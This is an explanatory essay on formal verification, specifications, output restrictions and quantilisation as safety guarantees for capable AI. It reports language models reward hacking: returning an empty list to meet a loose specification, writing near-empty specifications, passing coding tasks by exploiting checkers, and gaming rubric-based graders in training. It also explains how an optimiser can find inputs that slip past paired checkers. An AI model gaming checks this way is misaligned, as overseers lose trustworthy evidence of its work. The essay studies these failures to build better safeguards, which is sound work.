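# Formal verification and restricted outputs as safety guarantees for capable AI systems

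## What a safety guarantee claims

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system, as described, has a stated property in every case the description covers. Engineers have long used it on processors, compilers and operating-system kernels. Some AI researchers now want to use it, or something close to it, to make highly capable AI systems safe. Developers mostly judge such systems by testing them on many inputs and examining the outputs, but these researchers want a proof instead. Some would build the AI from parts with an exact logical or probabilistic meaning. Others would check its plans against a mathematical model of the world, or leave the AI as it is and restrict what it can output.

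All of these proposals must deal with an *optimiser*, a system that searches many possible outputs for those that score highest on some objective. A chess engine is an optimiser, and so is an AI agent that writes a hundred candidate programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests. The *output space* of a system is the set of all outputs it can produce, such as answers, actions or programs. The approach is attractive because if every output in that set is acceptable, nobody needs to know which one the optimiser will pick, or why. Whether a proof or a restriction can make a system safe whatever its objective depends on what the proof establishes, which is usually narrower than the word "proved" suggests.

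### From a program to a theorem

A verification project starts with a description of the system in a language that has an exact mathematical meaning. For software, the description is often the program's own code, plus rules that define what each instruction does. The *specification* is a precise statement of the property to be proved. A person or program then constructs a proof that the description implies the specification. Finally, a program called a *verifier* checks the proof and accepts or rejects the claim that the system meets its specification.

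Most formal verification relies on three techniques. Model checking searches the states a system can reach for one that violates the specification. Automated solvers take a logical formula, such as "some input makes this program crash", and either find such an input or show that none exists. Proof assistants check each step of a proof written by a person or an AI, and they can handle statements that are far too hard for automatic search.

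The programmer Shimizu (2026), in *日本企業がサーバーに侵入されまくっている現状を鑑み、「絶対無敵を目指すOS」を作ってみた*, describes a stripped-down operating system for web servers and the thirteen properties he checked with Kani, a model checker for the programming language Rust. One property was that the code reading web requests never reaches past the end of an array. Another was that the server never connects to a machine outside an approved list. All thirteen checks passed, but they were bounded, meaning that Kani explored executions only up to a fixed limit. The result therefore covers only executions within that limit.

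### Sorting a list

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". If the program receives a list *x* and returns a list *y* with entries y₁ to yₙ, the specification is:

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring entries that could be out of order. The proof is valid, so the verifier is right to accept the program even though it is useless.

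The missing condition is that the output must have the same elements as the input, each the same number of times:

count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every number v.

Now the empty list fails on every input except the empty one, and for any *x* exactly one *y* satisfies both conditions. A proof that the program meets both covers every finite list, including lists of a billion entries. It does not cover how long the program runs, how much memory it uses or whether it copies the list to a disk, because neither condition constrains any of those. The claim that only one *y* fits also assumes that "≤" puts all elements of the type into a single order. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language where a language model fills in the code behind a specification, defines sorting through the permutations of the input. To show that the result is unique, the model must also prove that "≤" gives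 such an order. If the type has no such order, the verifier flags the problem.

Language models have already walked through this hole. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a test of how well models write programs together with proofs, includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required a sorted output, and for every number x it required that

x is in the output ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the output).

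The empty list satisfies this condition, and the model returned it. The left side is false for every x, and the right side is also false because x occurs zero times in the output, so the two sides agree. Whoever wrote the specification presumably wanted two separate conditions, one on which elements appear and one on how often. As written, the formula rules out duplicates and elements that are not in the input, but it does not require any element of the input to appear.

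The program can also be right while the specification is nearly empty. In *VeriContest* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both a specification and a program for searching a sorted list. The program passed every test and the verifier accepted it, but the specification required only that the answer have two entries. The benchmark caught this because it checks specifications separately. Specialists may also get specifications wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one side of a dispute with the cryptography firm Cryspen, alleges that Cryspen's formal specification of an encryption standard had computed a different function from the published standard since its first version in August 2024. If that is correct, even finished proofs would have verified the code against the wrong function.

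No proof can settle whether a specification matches what people wanted, because what people want is not a mathematical object. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) calls auditing specifications perhaps the most important open problem in the area. Specifications can still be partly checked. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, human experts reviewed every specification, according to a Punjabi-language report by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both buggy versions insecure. This shows that the specification excludes at least those two flaws, whereas the sorting specification above could not have passed a similar test.

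Writing down the property to be proved helps find bugs even before anyone proves it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment on 21 known bugs in which a program broke an unstated rule. Claude Mythos 5, arguing informally that the code was correct, found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. The sample is small, and some of the newer models recalled the older bugs, but this would have helped in both conditions.

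### Assumptions, cases and property

Every guarantee in this field has the same form: if the assumptions hold, the property holds for all covered cases. In symbols, with A for the assumptions, C for the set of covered cases and P for the property:

A ⇒ (for every x in C, P(x)).

A reader can be misled about any of the three letters. In the sorting example, the mistake was about P. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, proposes that people drop the phrase "formally verified software" and say which properties of which object they have verified. That seems right, and it matters more than usual for AI because "safe" does not yet have a definition precise enough to serve as P. If P concerns effects outside the computer, the description must also include a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.

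The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the specification and usually the verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts something that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts everything that meets the specification. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Soundness is essential for safety, while incompleteness means that some good systems are rejected. Some incompleteness is unavoidable for rich enough properties because they are undecidable, so a rejection is weak evidence of a flaw. In *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the search task than Claude had, but the verifier rejected its proof because the argument about one loop made too little use of the fact that the list was sorted. That rejection doesn't establish whether the program itself was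 wrong.

Soundness can fail in practice. Lean, the proof assistant behind much recent AI mathematics, has a small trusted kernel, and other programs can independently check the proofs it exports (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). In July 2026 its developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week. One, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The second bug was worse because it also worked against the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited this bug. The developers say they pushed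 a fix one hour after the formal report (quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). An independent checker didn't have that bug but had a different one, and Lean's developers warn that a single proof could exploit both.

A careful announcement therefore covers each part separately. For the machine-checked proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Lean checked the steps, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. People can then focus on the statement and the axioms and leave the steps to Lean, which saves a lot of work. An Anthropic mathematician's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 175,000 source files, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann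 Hypothesis* describes the experts' task as confirming that the code states the problem correctly and that the proof hides no assumptions. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations of Lean specialists have since announced that they reviewed the code and are confident in it.

### Tests, statistical bounds and universal proofs

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks safety guarantees by the set of situations each covers. Empirical guarantees cover the inputs somebody tried, distributional guarantees cover inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, and universal guarantees cover every case in the set.

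Passing a million tests proves only that a program works on those million inputs, and the next input may still fail. Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem recently had Claude turn existing random-input tests for open-source libraries into specifications and then write proofs for them. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries do not crash under stated conditions, along with hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One of these bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random testing is unlikely to find it. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one processor design in a simulated Linux environment.

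The same million tests support a stronger statistical conclusion if we assume something about where inputs come from. Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently from some distribution and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/n, so a million tests without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million. A service that receives a billion inputs from the same distribution could still fail about 3,000 times. Moon and Varshney point to tools that compute bounds for language models, including C³LLM, which puts confidence intervals on the risk of harmful replies over whole conversations, and BEAVER, which bounds how often a model's output satisfies a constraint such as leaking no personal data.

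A bound on how often random inputs cause failures applies only to the distribution those inputs were drawn from, so it gives no protection when something is choosing the inputs, or the outputs, on purpose. For example, a model might misbehave only when its prompt contains one particular twenty-digit number. A million random twenty-digit numbers will almost certainly miss it, and the bound of three in a million will be true, but anyone who knows the number can trigger the failure every time.

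A universal proof has no such gap within the cases it covers. Moon and Varshney prove a theorem about the software layer between an AI agent and the outside world. It holds for every action the AI could issue, so the trusted base doesn't include the AI's training or strategy. The guarantee therefore applies whatever the AI is trying to do, but only under certain conditions, chiefly that the agent has no other way to affect anything outside. Their ranking also measures only coverage, not how likely the assumptions are to be true. A universal theorem with a false assumption can be worth less than a thousand tests on the actual hardware.

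### What seL4 proved and what it assumed

The best-known guarantee with explicitly stated assumptions is the proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes, assuming that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware are correct.

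The project has since shrunk that list. On some processor types it has shown that the machine code, too, behaves as the proof about the C code requires, so the compiler seL4 once had to trust has left the trusted base. Further proofs establish that the specification prevents one application from changing another's data without permission, from blocking its resources, or from reading its secrets. What remains appears in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

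- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up;
- hardware that works as the formal model predicts, with no tampering and within its operating conditions;
- correct management of the processor's caches;
- no misbehaviour by devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor;
- for the secrecy proof only, no leaks through channels missing from the model, and timing is such a channel;
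- the consistency of the underlying logic, and the correctness of the proof checker.

The project regards the last item as by far the least worrying. It also concedes that the predictions no longer hold if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

The record since 2009 closely matches this list. The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code: the start-up code and their assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. This is the project's own account, but it is consistent with Keles's remark that seL4 and other famous verified systems "had bugs", if those bugs were outside what the proofs covered. The developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to exercise the unproved parts and partly to check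 whether the specification describes what they intended.

Fifteen years without trouble are also empirical evidence that the assumptions about the trusted base hold up under ordinary use and ordinary attack. Researchers have now begun using AI to search such foundations directly for flaws. In the Anthropic experiments that Help Net Security describes, AI code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a hardware component that is supposed to guarantee that a chip runs only approved firmware. The flaw could let the chip run unapproved firmware. The same tests also found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and in the Linux component that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

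## How an optimiser finds the flaws in a constraint

A constraint on an AI's outputs can correctly permit or block almost every possible output and still fail almost every time the AI acts. Tests usually estimate the share of permitted outputs that are harmful, but safety depends on how likely the system is to choose a harmful one. When the system searches for its output, that likelihood can be vastly higher than the share.

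### Picking one output from a million

Suppose a filter permits 1,000,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. The system scores outputs by some objective, and the 10 harmful ones happen to score highest.

If the system picks at random, its output is harmful with probability 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. Now let it draw *n* outputs at random and keep the one with the highest score. A single harmful draw is enough to win, and all *n* draws miss the harmful ones with probability (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. So

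P(harm) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Outputs drawn | Chance that the chosen output is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |
| Full search of all outputs | 100% |

The filter is the same in every row. With a better filter that removed nine of the ten harmful outputs, the system would have to draw ten times as many candidates to reach the same risk, but a full search would still pick the one that remained. A capable optimiser also usually learns from earlier attempts or reasons about what the filter misses, so it may need far fewer attempts than the table suggests.

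The calculation assumes that harm is correlated with high scores. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the selected output is harmful with probability 0.00001 however long the search. If the harmful outputs score lowest, searching makes the system safer, because the higher-scoring of two draws is harmful only if both are, which happens once in ten billion. In an intermediate case, if the ten harmful outputs are scattered at random among the 10,000 highest-scoring ones, a full search picks a harmful one with probability 10/10,000, or 0.1 per cent, which is still a hundred times the rate for a random pick.

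A system that seeks harm scores outputs by how harmful they are, so it doesn't need a coincidental link between its score and harm. The attacker in the earlier example, who knew the one twenty-digit number that triggers a failure, was in this position. If a system doesn't seek harm and its score is unrelated to harm, a low share of harmful outputs does mean a low risk.

### Why the highest scores may be the harmful ones

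According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether this happens depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, or how often the measure is extremely far from the true goal. High scores still reflect the goal if huge errors are rare enough, but if they are common enough, the highest scores mostly come from errors, and pushing the measure up can make things worse. Ordinary testing gives little evidence of which case applies, because it mostly samples the middle of the distribution.

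Limited resources are another reason to expect trouble. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, each a number measuring something people value. Human utility U and a constraint function C both rise with every attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so at some point having more of one attribute means having less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximises an objective it has been given, which includes only some of the attributes.

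Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were above its floor, the robot could raise the objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, so the process would not have settled.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a platform that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, and none can go below zero. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the optimiser sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0. Utility is then about 14.1, whereas an equal split would give 20. Optimisation therefore leaves the platform worse off if its utility was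 above 14.1 at the start.

A stronger theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the states that C permits and that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the paper as "better AI => worse outcomes" when objectives are incomplete or wrong (Russell, in *Safe AI*), but his summary omits both conditions.

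*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) shows that the starting point matters, using an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Their total value is x + y, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though an incomplete objective can plainly do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

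Neth proposes a different condition, that some attribute the objective doesn't mention is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the objective eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This seems the better argument for safety purposes, because few people would dispute the condition if the attribute is human survival. But the result is still about the long run, and doesn't establish how much optimisation a system can do before things get worse.

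Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the robot holds all unmentioned attributes constant, and the objective values the others correctly, every gain on the objective is a real gain. But the robot must then hold constant attributes that nobody has listed. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals. In the model, this works if they know which attributes currently matter most, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Neth objects that people who could measure all of this wouldn't have needed an incomplete objective.

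### Experiments with flawed checkers

A system is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The simplest way to test for this is to generate more candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does so with AI models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A verifier with deliberate errors predicts the reward of N candidate actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest prediction. In a task of placing a frying pan, increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward without the error fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. In a group of human-safety tasks, safe completions fell from 82 per cent at N = 30 to 70 per cent at N = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent.

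The researchers picked these cases because they showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 cut violations from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent with the flawed verifier, and to 4.5 per cent with a perfect one. On average, then, search still helped with the flawed verifier, but it reduced violations by only about a fifth as much as it did with a perfect one.

Reinforcement learning is a more intensive form of search, because it repeatedly shifts a model towards whatever earned reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Another language model, the checker, determined the reward by marking each answer against a list of criteria. They used a weak checker and a strong one. The weak checker agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83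 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92 per cent of both. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit were ones that all three panel models rejected.

| Checker used in training | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
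| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Models two and four times the size showed the same pattern with the weak checker. A better checker helped, but it couldn't make up for flaws in the list of criteria. Judges who did not see the list preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong checker. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, much as the earlier sorting program met its specification but was useless.

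A developer who watches only the reward will not see any of this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for an idealised form of training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. If two worlds differ only in which of the accepted answers are correct, the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. Training then produces the same records with the same probabilities, so no program that reads the records can distinguish the two worlds. Errors can also compound because, all else equal, training reinforces them more strongly when they make up a larger share of accepted answers. They propose auditing some accepted answers for true correctness and feeding the results into training. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this.

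A verifier's measured accuracy therefore soon goes out of date. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that training moves a system towards outputs that the verifier misjudges, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Gandhudi degraded an exact verifier in seven realistic ways and trained models against each version. An audit of the degraded verifier, together with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure training would produce. But the audit used an exact verifier for comparison, and most real tasks don't have one.

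It is much less clear whether more capable models exploit checkers more often. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined coding tasks that models had apparently passed. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 12 of 49 tasks (24 per cent) through reward hacking, while its Claude Fable 5 passed 36 (73 per cent) that way. The rate then fell with Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Differences in the models' access to the network and the code's history may have affected these numbers.

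Other comparisons favour stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined as Anthropic's reasoning models improved, but its results could not rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. On science questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that weaker models cheat more often when stuck, but that stronger models' cheating more often leads to an answer that counts as correct.

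A model's training may affect its exploit rate more than its capability does. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model given further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. It describes this evidence as only suggestive and does not infer any general effect of scale.

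These results are compatible with the selection argument. A stronger model finds more exploits, but it also finds more honest solutions, which can outscore the exploits and so lower the average rate of cheating. This doesn't prevent cheating on tasks where the honest solution scores lower than an exploit or doesn't exist.

### Limiting the search

If the flaws are too hard to remove, a designer can limit how hard the system searches. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted base distribution D over outputs, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the outputs by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to D. With *q* = 1, it imitates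 the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a full search of everything the base distribution could produce.

The outputs it keeps have a total probability of *q* under D. To make them add up to 1, the quantiliser divides each probability by *q*, so it never picks an output *a* with more than 1/q times its original probability:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that output *a* does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

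expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

This bound can be used without knowing the function c, and it holds even if the most harmful outputs have the highest scores. In the example of a million outputs, let D be uniform and q = 0.01. The quantiliser keeps the top 10,000 outputs, including all ten harmful ones, so it has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a harmful one. This is exactly 100 times the base rate of 0.001 per cent. A full search is certain to pick a harmful output.

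Keeping the best of 100 random draws carries almost the same risk as using the quantiliser, because it multiplies the chance of any output by at most 100. But the quantiliser's pick ranks in the top 0.5 per cent on average, compared with the top 1 per cent for the best of 100. Taylor showed that, for a given cap on how much the chance of any output can be multiplied, no other method does better than the quantiliser.

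Developers more often limit the average distance between a model's outputs and the original model's, measured by KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that results fall further short of the ideal as the errors in the reward grow and the penalty on this distance shrinks. A limit on average distance is weaker than a cap on every output. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from its base distribution. Another distribution at the same distance could produce one of the ten harmful outputs 46 per cent of the time. A third option is to stop the search early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which picking the best of ever more candidates must eventually worsen true performance, and gives a method for choosing when to stop.

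The most obvious drawback of quantilisation is lost performance. Suppose only one in a million base outputs solves the problem. To solve it reliably, *q* must be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm. Quantilisation therefore suits tasks where somewhat better than human performance is good enough, but it can't safely produce things that people would almost never come up with.

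The bound is also only as good as the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how good the effects missing from the score can be. If ordinary actions do great hidden good as well as great hidden harm, the quantiliser may keep the harm and lose the good that balanced it. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

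Repeated decisions are another problem. Suppose an agent writes a twenty-bit message one bit at a time, and the base distribution is a fair coin. With *q* = 0.5, the agent keeps the better half of its options at each step, which is always a single bit. Each step at most doubles the risk. But if the agent scores each bit by the best message it can still lead to, after twenty steps it has written the highest-scoring of all 1,048,576 possible messages, as a full search would. Applying *q* once to the whole message would at most double the total risk, but an agent in a changing environment can't always choose its whole plan in advance.

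Carey's experiments were mildly encouraging for quantilisation. He gave agents misleading objectives in three simulated tasks, such as rewarding a walking robot for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise these objectives gamed them in all three tasks and had worse true performance than quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation of human play only in the walking task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

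Quantilisation also loses the main appeal of restricting outputs, which is that nobody has to know how the system chooses. The designer must control the choice and ensure that no other search happens inside the system. If the base distribution is itself a capable model with its own aims, its ordinary outputs may already be the result of a search, and nobody knows the base level of harm that the bound multiplies.

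## Building AI from logical and probabilistic components

Stuart Russell wants designers to know what happens inside an AI system because they built it from parts they understand. He calls this *well-founded AI*, and Russell gives it four elements:

- a foundation of parts with exact meanings, such as a probabilistic programming language;
- properties of the whole agent that follow from its parts and how they fit together;
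- verified software underneath;
- a secure digital ecosystem around it.

A *probabilistic program* is a program that defines a probability distribution, so that general algorithms can answer questions about it. In the ecosystem, computers would run only software that carries a proof of safety, and that software would run only on computers that check for the proof. This is meant to stop developers who would ignore the other three elements. Because "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell (2024), in *AI*, suggests proving that a system will not cross specific red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers.

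Most safety work instead starts from a finished neural network and tries to make it safe. Russell compares this to trying to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity after it lands on Earth, and he considers it hopeless. One reason to agree is that a finished network has no parts that anyone can specify. Suppose a self-driving car has a component that lists nearby pedestrians and their positions. Engineers can define a correct list, measure how often the component gets it wrong, and replace the component if it errs too often. In a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, no number in the middle layers has an agreed meaning, so engineers can only specify what the whole network should do.

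In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview by a funder of this work, Russell defines a system as well-founded if people can understand rigorously how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. Exact components help most with the first two. For example, a planner might come with a proof that it always returns the highest-scoring plan under its world model. But if the model wrongly gives a harmful plan the top score, the planner is guaranteed to return it. Russell has a separate proposal for this problem, in which the machine is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

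### Finding fake accounts with a probabilistic program

Logic describes what might be true, and probability describes how likely each possibility is. To combine the two, a probabilistic program defines a set of *possible worlds*, each a complete description in which every statement is true or false, and gives each world a probability. The probability of a statement is then the total probability of the worlds where it is true:

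P(statement) = sum of P(world) over all worlds where the statement holds.

Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives the example of an ordinary program that rolls three dice. Suppose the sum is known to be 13, and the question is how likely the second die is to be even. Of the 216 equally likely outcomes, 21 have the right sum, and the second die is even in 12 of those, so the answer is 12/21, or about 57 per cent. The programmer writes only the code for the rolls. A general inference algorithm computes the answer, and it can do the same for any other question about the dice.

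Russell's slides include a more useful model, which looks for people who run many fake accounts on a website. Its first lines are, slightly simplified:

number of people ~ 10^N(3, 1)

each person is honest with probability H, where H ~ Beta(20, 1)

logins per person = 1 if honest, otherwise ~ 10^N(2, 1)

N(3, 1) is a bell curve centred on 3, so there are typically about 1,000 people, though there could easily be 100 or 10,000. H averages about 95 per cent. Logic lets the program refer to people and logins without a list of either, and the program can even be uncertain how many people there are. These three lines imply that roughly five logins in six are fake, even though only about 48 out of 1,000 people are dishonest, because each dishonest person typically has 100 logins.

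The model also covers what the accounts do. If two logins with the same owner do business, one recommends the other with probability 0.99. Suppose, for illustration, that logins with different owners do so with probability 0.1, and that two logins that do business have a 10 per cent chance of sharing an owner. After one recommendation, the chance that they share an owner is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 52 per cent.

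If each recommends the other, it rises to 92 per cent.

A dishonest owner who has read the model could stop the fake accounts from recommending each other. The same calculation would then put the chance of a shared owner at about 0.001 per cent, so the accounts would look much less suspicious than they did before anyone examined them. The inference is correct, but the model assumes that cheats behave as they did before anyone was watching. A reviewer can find the 0.99 in the program and ask what happens if someone deliberately exploits it. The same assumption would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

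The best-known serious use is NET-VISA, which looks for nuclear tests in data from the seismic stations that monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The program models how many earthquakes and explosions to expect, how their waves travel, and how likely each station is to detect them. It then infers which events most plausibly caused the detections, 90 per cent of which are false alarms. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the United Nations' automated system missed 27.4 per cent of the 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, while NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent. NET-VISA's estimated location for North Korea's test of February 2013 was 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance.

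A precisely defined probabilistic model may still give only approximate answers. Every well-formed model in BLOG, the language of these examples, defines a single probability distribution, but there are usually far too many possible worlds to sum over. BLOG's general algorithm instead moves randomly from one world to another and estimates the probability of an answer from how often it holds in the worlds visited. Under standard conditions, the estimate converges on the right answer as the running time grows without limit, but nobody can say in general how close it is after a given time. Russell admitted that general inference "remains too slow" for most real applications, and NET-VISA needed a custom algorithm. A developer who verifies the model but uses a fast approximation to answer questions about it has to add the approximation to the trusted base.

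NET-VISA's miss rate was also measured on a year of mostly natural earthquakes. The model treats human-made explosions as equally likely anywhere on Earth, but a government hiding a test would look for a place where the stations detect explosions poorly.

### Adding up the failures of components

Engineers combine components through *contracts* of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". Two components fit together if the first one's B implies the second one's A. Suppose a hospital pump has one component that reads a patient's weight, another that calculates the dose, and a third that sets the flow. If the components fit together and the third one's B implies that the patient gets a safe dose, the pump is safe whenever all three satisfy their contracts. Engineers need to check the links as carefully as the components. If the first contract guarantees only "a positive number",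 the first component can satisfy it by reporting pounds. If the second component requires kilograms, the patient then gets 2.2 times the right dose.

Components that deal with the physical world usually fail now and then. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the events that each component breaks its contract, with probabilities 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum:

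P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 = 0.0008.

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, the exact figure is 0.00079983, so assuming independence barely tightens the bound. The bound weakens as a system runs for longer. Over 1,250 doses it reaches 1 and is no longer informative, although the actual chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent if the doses are independent.

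The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the checkers fail independently. Suppose two checkers examine each dose, each misses a dangerous one with probability 0.0001, and the dose goes through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss a dangerous dose is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. If they aren't, it can be as high as 0.0001, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Even if only one in a hundred of the first checker's misses has a cause that also makes the second miss the dose, both will miss at least one in a million dangerous doses, a hundred times the rate for independent misses.

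Like the statistical bounds described earlier, both the failure rates and the independence hold only for a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose the two checkers are independent on random inputs, but an optimiser searches for a harmful input that passes both. Random attempts would succeed once in a hundred million tries on average. If the optimiser receives each checker's verdict separately, and can change what the first checker examines without affecting the second, it needs about 10,000 tries for each, or 20,000 altogether. It can then reuse the input it finds, and both checkers will fail together every time.

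The union bound still holds, because it applies to every distribution, but nobody has measured the failure rates that should now go into it. A proved contract gives a much stronger guarantee, because within its assumptions the failure rate is zero for every input that satisfies A, including one chosen by an adversary. The designer must then check A while the system runs, or the optimiser will search for inputs that violate it.

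This suggests proving as many contracts as possible and measuring only the rest. But nobody can prove a useful contract for the component that finds pedestrians in an image, because nobody has a formal definition of an image that contains a pedestrian. Measured rates are therefore hardest to avoid where a system takes in information from the world, which is also where an adversary usually has the most freedom.

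### The most pessimistic plausible theory

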